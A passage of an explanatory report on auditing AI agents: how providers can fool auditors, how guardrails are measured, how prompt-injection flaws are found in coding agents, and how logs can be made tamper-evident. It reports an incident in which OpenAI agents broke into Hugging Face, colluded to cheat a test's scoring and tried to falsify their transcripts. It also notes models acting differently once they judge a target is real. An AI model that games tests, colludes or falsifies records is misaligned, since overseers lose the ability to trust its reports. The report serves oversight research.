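These tests need fairly direct access to a model. The shop can use them to check the model it rents, but they suit its customers less well. If a customer asked the refund agent to pick a colour, it would probably reply that it handles refunds. Customers could still resend a fixed set of ordinary refund questions every week, but they couldn't tell whether a change in the answers came from the model, a guardrail or the shop's instructions.

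A reseller can also spoil a safety test by substituting a different model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Of 24 endpoints from three resellers, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a medical exam, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

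Harmfulness scores on the resellers' endpoints were sometimes below the official score and sometimes up to nearly twice as high. An auditor who reached the model through such a reseller could therefore pass an unsafe model or fail a safe one. These resellers sell access in regions where the official services are unavailable, so the failure rate can't be applied to ordinary cloud providers.

### Different accounts and regions

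A provider may also treat customers differently at the same moment, because it is trying out a new version, following local law or restricting suspicious accounts. Thousands of messages from one account can't reveal this. Suppose the shop gives 5% of its customers a version of the agent with a looser refund limit. An auditor with five randomly chosen accounts has only a 23% chance of having at least one account with the looser limit. A 95% chance requires 59 accounts.

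The same reasoning applies to days and regions. A careful auditor sends the same requests from several accounts and places within a short period, then repeats them on other days. An auditor who tested from only one account in one city should say so in the report.

### When the system recognises the auditor

All these calculations assume that the system treats the auditor like anyone else. Suppose a provider can recognise every audit request, and answers those with the advertised model while giving ordinary customers a cheaper one. The auditor then receives exactly what an honest provider would have sent. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest providers will also flag this dishonest one only 5% of the time, and more queries of the same kind won't help.

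An audit can also mislead when the system recognises only some of the auditor's requests. Suppose the refund agent fails on 2% of ordinary hostile requests, but the shop's system recognises 90% of the auditor's requests and handles those perfectly. The auditor then sees a failure rate of 0.2%, and the chance of seeing no failures in 300 requests rises from about 0.2% to 55%.

The auditor's best defence is to look like a customer. Whatever rule a provider uses to pick out audit requests, the share of audit requests it catches can exceed the share of ordinary requests it catches by at most the total variation distance between the two kinds of traffic. This distance is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.1, a rule that catches 90% of audit requests also catches at least 80% of ordinary ones, so the provider would have to treat most of its customers honestly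 to fool the auditor.

An auditor's hostile request will never look like an ordinary customer's message, but it can look like a real attacker's. New accounts, perfect spelling and a thousand messages in an hour can also reveal that the sender is an auditor.

Wang and colleagues tried several ways to fool their tool-choice test. They trained a small model to copy a larger one's choices on 48 tasks. The small model passed on those tasks but failed on 12 it had not seen, so an auditor should keep some test tasks private and replace them often. Telling a cheaper model to imitate the advertised one didn't work, even with examples of the advertised model's choices.

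Mixing in answers from a cheaper model worked better. The test no longer raised an alarm when half the answers came from GPT-4o and half from the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. For a newer pair, GPT-5.4 and its mini version, the alarm stopped when only 40% of the answers were genuine. The researchers conclude that the need to serve so many genuine answers limits the benefit of cheating. That seems too reassuring, since a provider using the newer pair could replace 60% of its answers and still pass.

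A model may also behave differently in a test even if its provider hasn't instructed it to. In Anthropic's 2026 cyber incidents, one model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while another carried on. So a model's conclusion about whether it is in a test can affect what it does, although a handful of runs is too few to tell how often.

An auditor can look for this in the refund agent by sending pairs of requests. One version has obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names and round sums, and the other uses details like those in real orders. A difference in refusal rates would suggest that the agent reacts to the signs. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

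### What an outsider can see besides the chat

An agent acts on the world, so an outsider can often check the effects of its actions as well as what it says. A customer who tests the refund agent can compare its claims with the order page, the emails they receive and any refund to their card.

With permission, the auditor can also open a test account and plant in it an invented email address that appears nowhere else. If a stranger later writes to that address, it must have leaked from the account. Using different addresses for web chat and email would show which route the leak took. If no one writes, the address may still have leaked to someone who hasn't used it. The auditor can also put a link to their own web server in a message and check the server's records to see whether the agent opened it.

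An auditor can detect hidden text from billing data, because many model services report how many tokens they processed and the auditor knows how many were in the request. Wang and colleagues compared these figures on 75 endpoints and found that 44% of the endpoints didn't match the model's official format. In some cases, the provider had evidently added extra instructions. The auditor can tell from the count that something was added, but can't determine its content.

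Agents that run on the user's computer expose much more, because the user can watch network traffic and changes to files. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a tool that uses this access to compare an agent's handling of personal data with its privacy policy.

AudAgent first asks several language models to turn the policy into a structured list. Each entry gives a type of data, when the company collects it, what the company uses it for, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. The tool combines the models' readings by majority vote. If three models each read a clause correctly 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right 97% of the time. In practice, all three may misread the same ambiguous clause.

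While the agent runs, a program on the user's computer searches its incoming and outgoing messages for personal data. AudAgent checks each piece against the list. If the policy allows the company to share an address with a delivery firm but the agent sends it to an advertising service, the user sees a warning.

Using the AudAgent tool, Zheng and colleagues found that many privacy policies don't explicitly protect highly sensitive data such as US social security numbers. Agents running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek often didn't refuse to process such numbers through outside tools. An agent can therefore follow its privacy policy and still do something its user would object to. AudAgent can itself block the transfer of such data to outside tools.

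AudAgent can monitor only what passes through the user's computer. The refund agent's harness runs on the shop's servers, so the shop could use AudAgent but a customer could not. Even on the user's machine, AudAgent can't check what happens to data after another company receives it. If a company promises in its policy to delete chats after 30 days, AudAgent can record the promise and the transfer, but someone has to look inside the company's systems to confirm the deletion.

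### Claims that queries can and cannot support

With queries and other outside observations, an auditor can establish that:

- **A failure exists.** One improper payment in the payment records is enough.
- **The failure rate on a stated kind of request is below a stated bound.** The claim covers the accounts and dates tested, and depends on independent trials and a judge with known error rates.
- **The answers differ from a reference or from earlier answers.** The auditor should give the test's false alarm rate.
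- **Data reached somewhere it should not have.** A unique piece of planted data can show this.

Queries alone cannot establish that:

- **No failure exists.** A longer clean run lowers the bound but never brings it to zero.
- **The rate holds for other kinds of request.** This includes attacks that someone designs after seeing how the agent responds.
- **A particular change caused a difference.** A new model, a hidden prompt and a changed setting can look alike.
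- **Other customers get the same treatment.** The system may recognise the auditor or vary by account and region.
- **The protective layers will be the same tomorrow.** The provider can replace any of them overnight.

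## What does fuller access add, and who can require it?

Fuller access lets an auditor examine the protective layers one at a time, which is impossible through messages to the finished agent alone. With the shop's logs, settings and code, the auditor can find out which layer stopped an attack, measure what one guardrail contributes and confirm that every refund above $50 waits for an employee. Few outsiders can require this access. The strongest legal power described below applies to companies that develop models, so an auditor of the refund agent normally needs the shop's agreement.

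### What each level of access makes answerable

| Access | A question that becomes answerable | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Can this customer get $400 without approval? | Which layer failed, and whether other routes exist |
| Queries, logs and guardrail decisions | Which layer stopped each request? | Whether it was right to stop it |
| Configuration and system prompts | Does the guardrail cover email as well as chat? | Whether the code follows the settings |
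| Source code | Does every route to the payment system pass the $50 check? | What the model will choose to do |
| Model weights | Do the model's refusals hide a harmful ability that it still has? | What the agent's tools would let it do with that ability |
| Documents and staff | Did anyone test the guardrail before launch, and what did they find? | Whether the answers are true |

These levels of access don't follow a strict order. The shop can hand over its source code but not the rented model's weights, while a researcher who has the weights may know nothing about the shop's settings. An audit report should therefore state the level of access for each component.

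### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for fuller access. It distinguishes white-box access, which it uses to mean access to the model's weights and inner workings, from "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, training data and deployment details. Its argument against relying on queries alone has five premises.

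An AI model has so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can therefore miss rare failures, such as those caused by a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Casper and colleagues conclude that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Calculations from test runs that find no failures support this conclusion.

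An auditor who can only query the system also can't study its components separately. The paper's examples of such components include input and output filters. For an agent, this is probably the most important limitation, because the repair depends on which layer failed.

The third premise is that black-box results can mislead. They depend on which questions the auditor thought to send, and a developer who knows the tests can change the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

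The model's explanations are unreliable too. If the auditor asks the refund agent why it turned down a claim, the model will give a plausible reason, but research cited by Casper and colleagues found that such reasons often don't match how the model reached its decision.

Finally, queries are little help in fixing failures. The developer can train the model on the examples it failed on, but this may not remove the underlying cause.

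White-box access adds three kinds of test. First, the auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the model's output, which makes searching for failures far more efficient than trial and error. Second, the auditor can look for particular information inside the model. For example, an auditor might worry that a model flatters users by matching their politics. If no classifier could identify a user's politics from the model's internal state, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of sample chats. Third, the auditor can train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability reappears.

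Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect, and that analyzing large models thoroughly is an unsolved problem. Their argument is also mainly about models, and someone with the complete weights of the shop's rented model would still not know whether the goodwill tool skips the $50 check. For most questions about the refund agent, the shop's code and settings would be more useful than the weights.

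*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that any informative audit needs. Queries provide concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, reflect how it would behave in practice, and carry fewer risks than stronger access. The two positions are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary without being enough. An auditor who only read the refund agent's code might approve a payment rule that the engineers had never deployed, a mistake that one test payment would reveal.

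### Leaks, trade secrets and cost

Companies object that auditors could leak a model's weights or other trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer with technical, physical and legal protections.

The proposed technical solution is an interface that lets auditors run any analysis they like on a model without copying its weights. In another version, auditors develop tests on mock copies of the model and data, and the company then runs those tests on the real ones. Neither is a finished solution. Some results that look harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes about particular requests. They describe designing an interface that is flexible, thorough and secure as an open research problem.

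A company can protect its secrets during an audit by having auditors work on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes this approach with its more than 300 inspectors, who visit nuclear facilities. Companies can also borrow legal safeguards from financial auditing, which relies on confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. But they say it is unclear whether, without legal backing, a company could motivate visiting auditors to protect its secrets as well as employees do.

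They say less about cost. They accept that on-site work is expensive, but point out that a developer's own code can save auditors a lot of effort. Working out from scratch how to train a model further, for example, can take weeks or months. Using the developer's code lowers the auditor's costs but doesn't pay for the developer's staff time.

These objections are weaker for the refund agent. The auditor can read the payment rule on one of the shop's computers, and nobody has to release weights. The guardrail vendor has more to protect, but it could give the auditor a test account that returns the guardrail's scores as well as its verdicts.

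### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much of it rests on the company's word. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system's properties. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation.

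AAL-1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). They want the leading developers to soon reach AAL-2, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company they audit.

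Access should grow with the level and scope of the audit. The proposal covers model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect the most sensitive material, a company could show it to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Alternatively, an AI system could summarise material that the company can't share directly. The auditor would then depend on the summary, so this option seems better suited to finding leads than to settling a disputed point.

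Brundage and colleagues also want findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For the refund agent, a finding about the guardrail's error rate could lapse when the vendor releases a new version, while one about the $50 rule could remain valid until someone changes the payment code.

The paper's contributors come from more than 25 organisations, but Brundage and colleagues note that being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim or an endorsement by the author's organisation. Some of these organisations test or insure AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits. The proposal is also about auditing developers, so the shop could learn a good deal about its supplier from an AAL-2 audit of the company behind the refund agent's model, but nothing about its own payment tools.

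### Measuring a layer by switching it off

The cleanest way to measure what a layer contributes is to compare the agent's results with the layer on and then with it off, as suggested earlier for the shop's guardrail.

The result depends on which other layers are running. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 hostile requests to a copy of the refund agent in each of four settings.

| Input guardrail | Output guardrail | Harmful answers |
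|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 60 |
| On | Off | 15 |
| Off | On | 18 |
| On | On | 10 |

The input guardrail prevents 45 harmful answers when it works alone, but only eight when the output guardrail is also on. Cancelling the input guardrail today would therefore let through eight more harmful answers, but if the output guardrail failed, the shop would rely on the input guardrail to prevent all 45. An auditor who tested only with the output guardrail on might call the input guardrail nearly useless, although it is a good backup.

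Random variation can hide a small difference, so the auditor should compare results request by request. Suppose 12 requests produce a harmful answer only with the input guardrail off, and four only with it on. The guardrail is unlikely to have caused those four, so they probably reflect the model's randomness. If the guardrail made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to four would occur about 8% of the time, so even if the test included 1,000 requests, the auditor couldn't be confident that the guardrail adds anything to the full system. Repeating each request several times would help.

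The UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026 used half of this design. The institute ran one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to stop people from using the model for hacking, were disabled. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute disabled some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards to test the models' maximum capabilities.

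Switching the classifiers off was right for that purpose, because a model that looks harmless behind a classifier may be dangerous without it. But those runs measure only the model. To find out what the classifiers contribute, testers would have to repeat the challenge with them on. Comparisons between models need the same caution. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This finding covers the models' behaviour but not the protection around them.

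Some layers can't be switched off. A model's refusals come from its training, so the closest equivalent to turning them off is to use a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. The shop can't create one, and a developer would have good reason not to give it to most auditors.

### What an audit from source code finds

*AgentLens* shows what an auditor can do with an agent's code and configuration. It uses them to map the agent's components, such as its tools, memory and connections to the model, and the calls and data that pass between them. It then marks known and suspected weaknesses on the map, along with the guardrails, permission checks and approval steps that could block an attack.

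Next, the system traces paths from places where outside text enters to operations that could do damage. It tests each path by running the agent in a realistic conversation of up to five turns with its normal defences on. A weakness counts only if the run produces a security violation, and security experts review the results.

The researchers applied this to five open-source coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. They tested 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, taking about 40 minutes per agent on average. Twelve of the vulnerabilities have received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws.

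Finding vulnerabilities required running the agent as well as reading its code. On a sixth agent, Langflow, *AgentLens* confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, whereas *Agent Audit*, which analyses code without executing it, reported only false alarms, including dummy passwords in test files. *AgentLens* also found fewer vulnerabilities in Aider when the researchers withheld information about the agent's defences, partly because Aider's own checks stopped some of the tests.

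A flaw in Aider shows why an auditor should read the code behind an approval step. Aider asked the user to confirm before it fetched a web address, but never checked whether the address led to an internal system. A test that checked only whether the user had approved the fetch would have missed this flaw.

A clean result from this method is weaker evidence than a confirmed flaw. *AgentLens* found 15 of a separate set of 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the five main agents.

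The researchers describe only the 12 flaws with CVE numbers, so nobody else can judge how visible the other 32 would have been from outside. The table groups the 12 by type, and its last column is a judgement of how visible each type would have been to a tester who could only send text and files to a hosted copy of the agent and read what came back.

| Flaw | Number | Could this tester have found it? |
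|---|---|---|
| Text planted in files, code or tool responses steers the agent | 4 | Yes, by planting harmless text and watching the result |
| A supplied coding standard leads to unsafe database code | 2 | Yes, by reading the code the agent writes |
| The agent reads files outside its workspace | 1 | Yes, if it returns the contents |
| The agent changes files outside its workspace | 1 | Only if it can also read the changed file back |
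| The agent contacts internal network addresses | 1 | Partly, because the tester may not see where the request went |
| The agent runs planted code without a sandbox | 1 | Partly, because the tester may not see what the code could reach |
| The agent skips a project's checks before saving code | 1 | Only with a view of the project's records |
| The agent sends a login code without encryption | 1 | No, because the flaw never appears in the conversation |

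On this reading, the tester could have demonstrated seven of the 12 flaws, and with luck a few more. So besides revealing flaws that are invisible from outside, source code greatly reduces guesswork about where to look and shows which line to repair. The result may not apply to customer service agents, since all five agents are coding agents with unusually broad access to files and commands.

### Why the operator's records are not error rates

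An auditor who gets the shop's logs will find a block rate, the share of messages that the guardrail stopped. Pal and colleagues, who run Uber's guardrail, warn that this rate measures neither false positives nor how well the guardrail protects, because error rates can only be calculated from cases where the correct answer is known.

Suppose the guardrail blocked 300 of 10,000 messages last month. The log would show the same 3% block rate whether the guardrail missed 10% of the attacks or 60%. If 200 messages were hostile and it stopped 180 of them, it missed 10% and also blocked 120 messages from honest customers. If 500 were hostile and it stopped only 200, it missed 60% and blocked 100 messages from honest customers.

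Uber uses a stronger language model to judge sampled conversations without showing it the guardrail's decisions. Independent reviewers then examine the cases where the two results differ. They also check a sample of the cases where the results match, because both models can make the same mistake.

The effect can be large. Suppose the shop's guardrail passed 9,700 messages and the stronger model flags 60 of them, 40 of which reviewers decide should have been blocked. The reviewers also read 300 of the other 9,640 messages and find two more attacks. Scaled up, those two represent about 64 missed attacks, which raises the estimated total from 40 to roughly 104. The estimate is imprecise, because two cases in 300 are consistent with about eight to 230 missed attacks among the 9,640 messages.

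Other details of the records can mislead an auditor. At Uber, 2.1% of production prompts exceed a length limit, and the system rejects them before they reach the guardrail model. Counting those rejections as guardrail decisions would inflate the block rate. Uber also keeps only samples of the conversations and deletes them after a set period. This protects customers' privacy, but an auditor who arrives after the deletion may find thousands of decisions and no text to check them against. The shop should agree with its auditor in advance on which samples to keep.

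Pal and colleagues report that Uber's guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions in production and wrongly allows less than 2% of those it should stop. These are the company's own figures. An outside auditor with access to the reviewed cases could check them by having different people relabel a sample.

### An investigation after the event

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

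OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions. The company also let METR analyse the data with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had no cyber classifiers, because the classifiers had interfered with the work.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or query the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They had to ask for each set of data. The agreed scope was seven questions about a period of less than three weeks, and it excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's plans for repair. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says the report notes any important removals.

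METR concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could cheat. The test contributed to this behaviour, because many of its tasks were impossible and the agents looked for other ways to pass. Some agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts.

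Extra access changed the findings. METR had planned one two-day visit and at first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI later invited the team back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

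They also checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor of the refund agent could do the same by picking 100 payments from the bank's records and looking for each in the agent's log.

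The volume of material was a serious weakness because the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. METR says its AI assistants made errors, sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and could have lied without the team noticing.

METR's work was closer to an incident investigation than to an audit in this report's sense, because it answered factual questions and did not judge OpenAI against criteria. It also left open whether the protective layers would have worked, which is the question that matters most here. METR thought the cyber classifiers, which OpenAI had turned off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not test this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future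 investigations to cover which safeguards were active and what in training caused the behaviour. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

METR also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law require it after serious incidents.

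### Who can require access

The European Commission has the strongest of the powers considered here. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and fine a provider that refuses. These powers took effect in August 2026.

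They apply to the developer of the refund agent's model, not the shop. The Commission's AI Office can also supervise an AI system when the same company built both the system and its underlying model, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The shop rents its model, so national authorities supervise its agent. These authorities can demand source code only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a refund agent would not normally be one.

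As proposed in 2025, California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, but it would not give them a right of access to any company. Another California bill, SB 813, in its original 2025 version, would let approved private bodies certify AI models and applications. It could therefore cover companies that make agents as well as model developers, but only those that volunteered.

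Developers have also promised outside scrutiny. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an external auditor at each company. Neither the accord nor the pledges on embedded evaluators cover a business that builds an agent on one of these companies' models.

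Contracts are the more practical way to require access to the shop's own layers. When the shop signs with its guardrail vendor, it can ask for audit rights, such as seeing error rates, receiving notice of new versions and having an auditor test the product. A small shop has little bargaining power over a large model developer, but its insurer or a big customer may have more over the shop. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments make audits of frontier AI a condition of their purchases. A public body that buys a customer service agent could set the same condition for the whole agent, including its permissions and payment rules.

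## How can an auditor trust the evidence it is given?

An auditor can rely on a record if the audited company could not have altered it and someone outside the company kept a matching one. Most of what the company hands over meets neither condition. Its own software writes the logs, its engineers export the configuration files, and the claim that the guardrail was on comes from the company itself.

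Evidence about a guardrail needs a date, because the guardrail can change quickly. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* describes a security alert that fires when someone deletes one of Amazon's cloud guardrails or loosens its policies, which takes a single API call. A configuration file therefore proves little about which settings were in force even a day before the auditor read it.

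Records can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models read the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. In 19 of 28 runs of one harness, SWE-agent, the saved record looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection.

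### Three grades for one audit

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading every audit of an agent from 0 to 3 on three questions.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor's AI tools share with the agent? | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review themselves | Model version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the agent |
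| 1 | The same management, through a second team | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider, but not the agent |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud host | The provider, but only by inventing a record before committing it to the log |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No trained component, and no route to the data | Only someone who has broken the attestation hardware |

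An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit gets 0 if the auditor runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

When a company won't disclose its components, the second grade can't exceed 1, because an auditor can't assume that unknown components differ. If the shop's guardrail vendor doesn't reveal which open model it started from, that alone would limit the second grade to 1. Disclosure also has to cover what was loaded at run time. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a guardrail package that silently failed to load most of its rules, although its name and version hadn't changed.

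The argument for using the lowest grade is that defeating one safeguard is enough to get an undeserved good opinion. A captured auditor will sign anything, an auditor with the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent missed, and altered evidence can be made to support any conclusion. An average would give the regulator's auditor a 1, even though none of the evidence that auditor read was reliable.

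The rule assumes that a 2 on one scale is equivalent to a 2 on another, and Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that nothing guarantees this. If they split one level of a scale into two, some audits would get a different grade even though the auditors had done the same work.

### The mathematics of shared blind spots

Suppose the agent's guardrail and the auditor's scoring model each miss a harmful answer with probability p. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it with probability p². If the mistakes have a correlation ρ, between 0 for unrelated and 1 for identical, the probability is:

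both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The added term is the covariance of the two misses, which is their correlation ρ times the variance of a single miss, p(1 − p). If p is 10%, the share of harmful answers that both miss is 1% when ρ is 0, about 5% when ρ is 0.44, and 10% when ρ is 1, at which point the auditor's model adds nothing.

Suppose the refund agent writes 1,000 harmful answers and its output guardrail lets 100 through to customers. The auditor then uses the same guardrail to score those 100 answers.

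| Auditor's scoring model, which also misses 10% | ρ | Harmful answers it finds, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The same guardrail with the same settings | 1 | 0 |
| A different model with partly shared blind spots | 0.44 | 50 |
| A model with unrelated blind spots | 0 | 90 |

An auditor in the top row would report that no customer received a harmful answer. One good reason to identify the shop's guardrail is therefore to avoid using the same guardrail to score the answers.

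Adding more models helps less than it seems to. If every pair of n reviewers has correlation ρ, together they are worth this many independent reviewers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine model judges with a ρ of 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent judges (9 / 4.52). An unlimited number would be equivalent to about 2.3 (1 / 0.44).

Ghanem and Al-Bander derived the correlation of 0.44 from the rounded figure of two effective votes in Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The judges, drawn from seven model families, classified how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli had labels from 100 people for each pair. All nine judges disagreed with the human majority on 51 pairs, where independent judges would have done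 so on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. They judged sentence pairs rather than audit findings, so the figure for auditors could be quite different. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different model therefore helps, but many of the errors still overlap.

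Correlations between pairs of reviewers also can't show how many faults a large panel would miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander fitted two models to the same pairwise figures. In the first, some faults are undetectable by any reviewer, and a panel of nine misses 4.6% of faults. In the second, faults only vary in difficulty, and the panel misses 0.9%. Measurements on panels of at least three reviewers would be needed to tell which model is right.

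A check that uses no AI avoids much of this problem. To test the $50 rule, a short program can compare the list of payments with the list of approvals. It should get the payments from the payment company, because a program that reads them through the agent's own connection inherits any fault in that connection.

### A calculated case

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their scheme to a hypothetical agent that checks a company's invoices against its orders and deliveries. They calculate how often an audit would find and report a fault that the agent had missed. The internal audit gets grades of 1, 0 and 1 because a second team uses models from the same family as the agent's and reads the provider's logs. The external audit gets grades of 2, 3 and 3 because a separate firm uses different components and attested records.

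| Fault | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction suppresses an alert | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| A duplicate invoice names a different payee | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| An operator rewrites the log | 0% | 90.0% |
| The agent and the auditor's AI secretly coordinate | 0% | 77.3% |

The researchers assumed the values behind these percentages, and nobody has measured them in a real audit. For the internal audit, they assumed that 90% of the second model's misses have a cause it shares with the agent, which leaves it catching 9.9% of what the agent missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%. For the external audit, they assumed that the firm reports 90% of what it catches. The two zeros come from assuming that an auditor can't find any of those faults in logs the operator could have rewritten.

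With other plausible values, the 5.9% could be as low as 2.0% or as high as 15.7%. If the external firm's advantage came only from its rule-based checks, its 77.3% would fall to 45.8%. The model also leaves out the cost of false alarms and anything the internal team's staff would find on their own. The gap between the two audits persists under all the settings the researchers tried, but its size depends on their choices.

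An external firm that runs the agent's own model family on tamper-evident records finds 8.9% of the faults in its worst category, while an internal team with different components and attested records finds 51.6%. If these figures are even roughly right, an organization that can afford only one improvement should change its auditor's tools rather than switch to an external one.

Ghanem and Al-Bander found more reasons in the same calculations to doubt their rule of using the lowest grade. Across all 64 combinations of grades, the lowest grade overstated the worst-case result 27% of the time, compared with 92% for an average of the three. Multiplying the grades together overstated it only 16% of the time, but understated it more often. Results also vary widely among audits with the same lowest grade, from 0% to 51.6% at grade 1. The internal team's audit described above is at grade 1, so it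 fails the suggested minimum for high-risk systems, a 2 on every scale, even though an audit that just meets that minimum finds less (45.8%). The researchers keep the rule mainly because it is easy to read and identifies the weakest part of the audit. They also want every report to print all three grades, which seems the more important part of the proposal.

### Making a log hard to rewrite

A tamper-evident log relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that change if anyone alters the data. In a typical design, described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), each row of the log holds a sequence number, the previous row's hash, and its own hash, which the system computes from those two items and the row's contents. If an engineer changes a $400 refund in row 40 to $40, the row no longer matches its hash. If the engineer then corrects that hash, it no longer matches the copy stored in row 41.

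An engineer who controls the whole log can get round this by recomputing every row from 40 onwards. Digital signatures don't prevent this if the shop holds the signing key, because the shop can sign the new rows too. The defence is to deposit the latest hash with an outsider at intervals, so that a rewritten log no longer produces the hash the outsider holds. The outsider must be independent of the shop because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log that stays within the operator's control still requires trust in the operator.

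A dishonest shop could also keep two internally consistent logs and show one to its auditor and the other to its insurer. To prevent this, *NovaFabric* (2026) has several independent witnesses sign each deposited hash before anyone accepts it. The auditor and the insurer can then check their copies against the same signed value.

None of this guarantees that the entries are true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness and made the harness write false records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification all 28 times because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that completeness is not a goal of its design, which protects only the events that reach the recorder.

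The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it doesn't require those records to be tamper-evident.

### A second record

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a second record that the harness doesn't write. Their test environment logged what passed between the harness and the model, and what the agent did to its surroundings. They then compared this log with the harness's own record. An event that appears only in the log suggests that the harness left it out, while one that appears only in the harness's record may have been made up.

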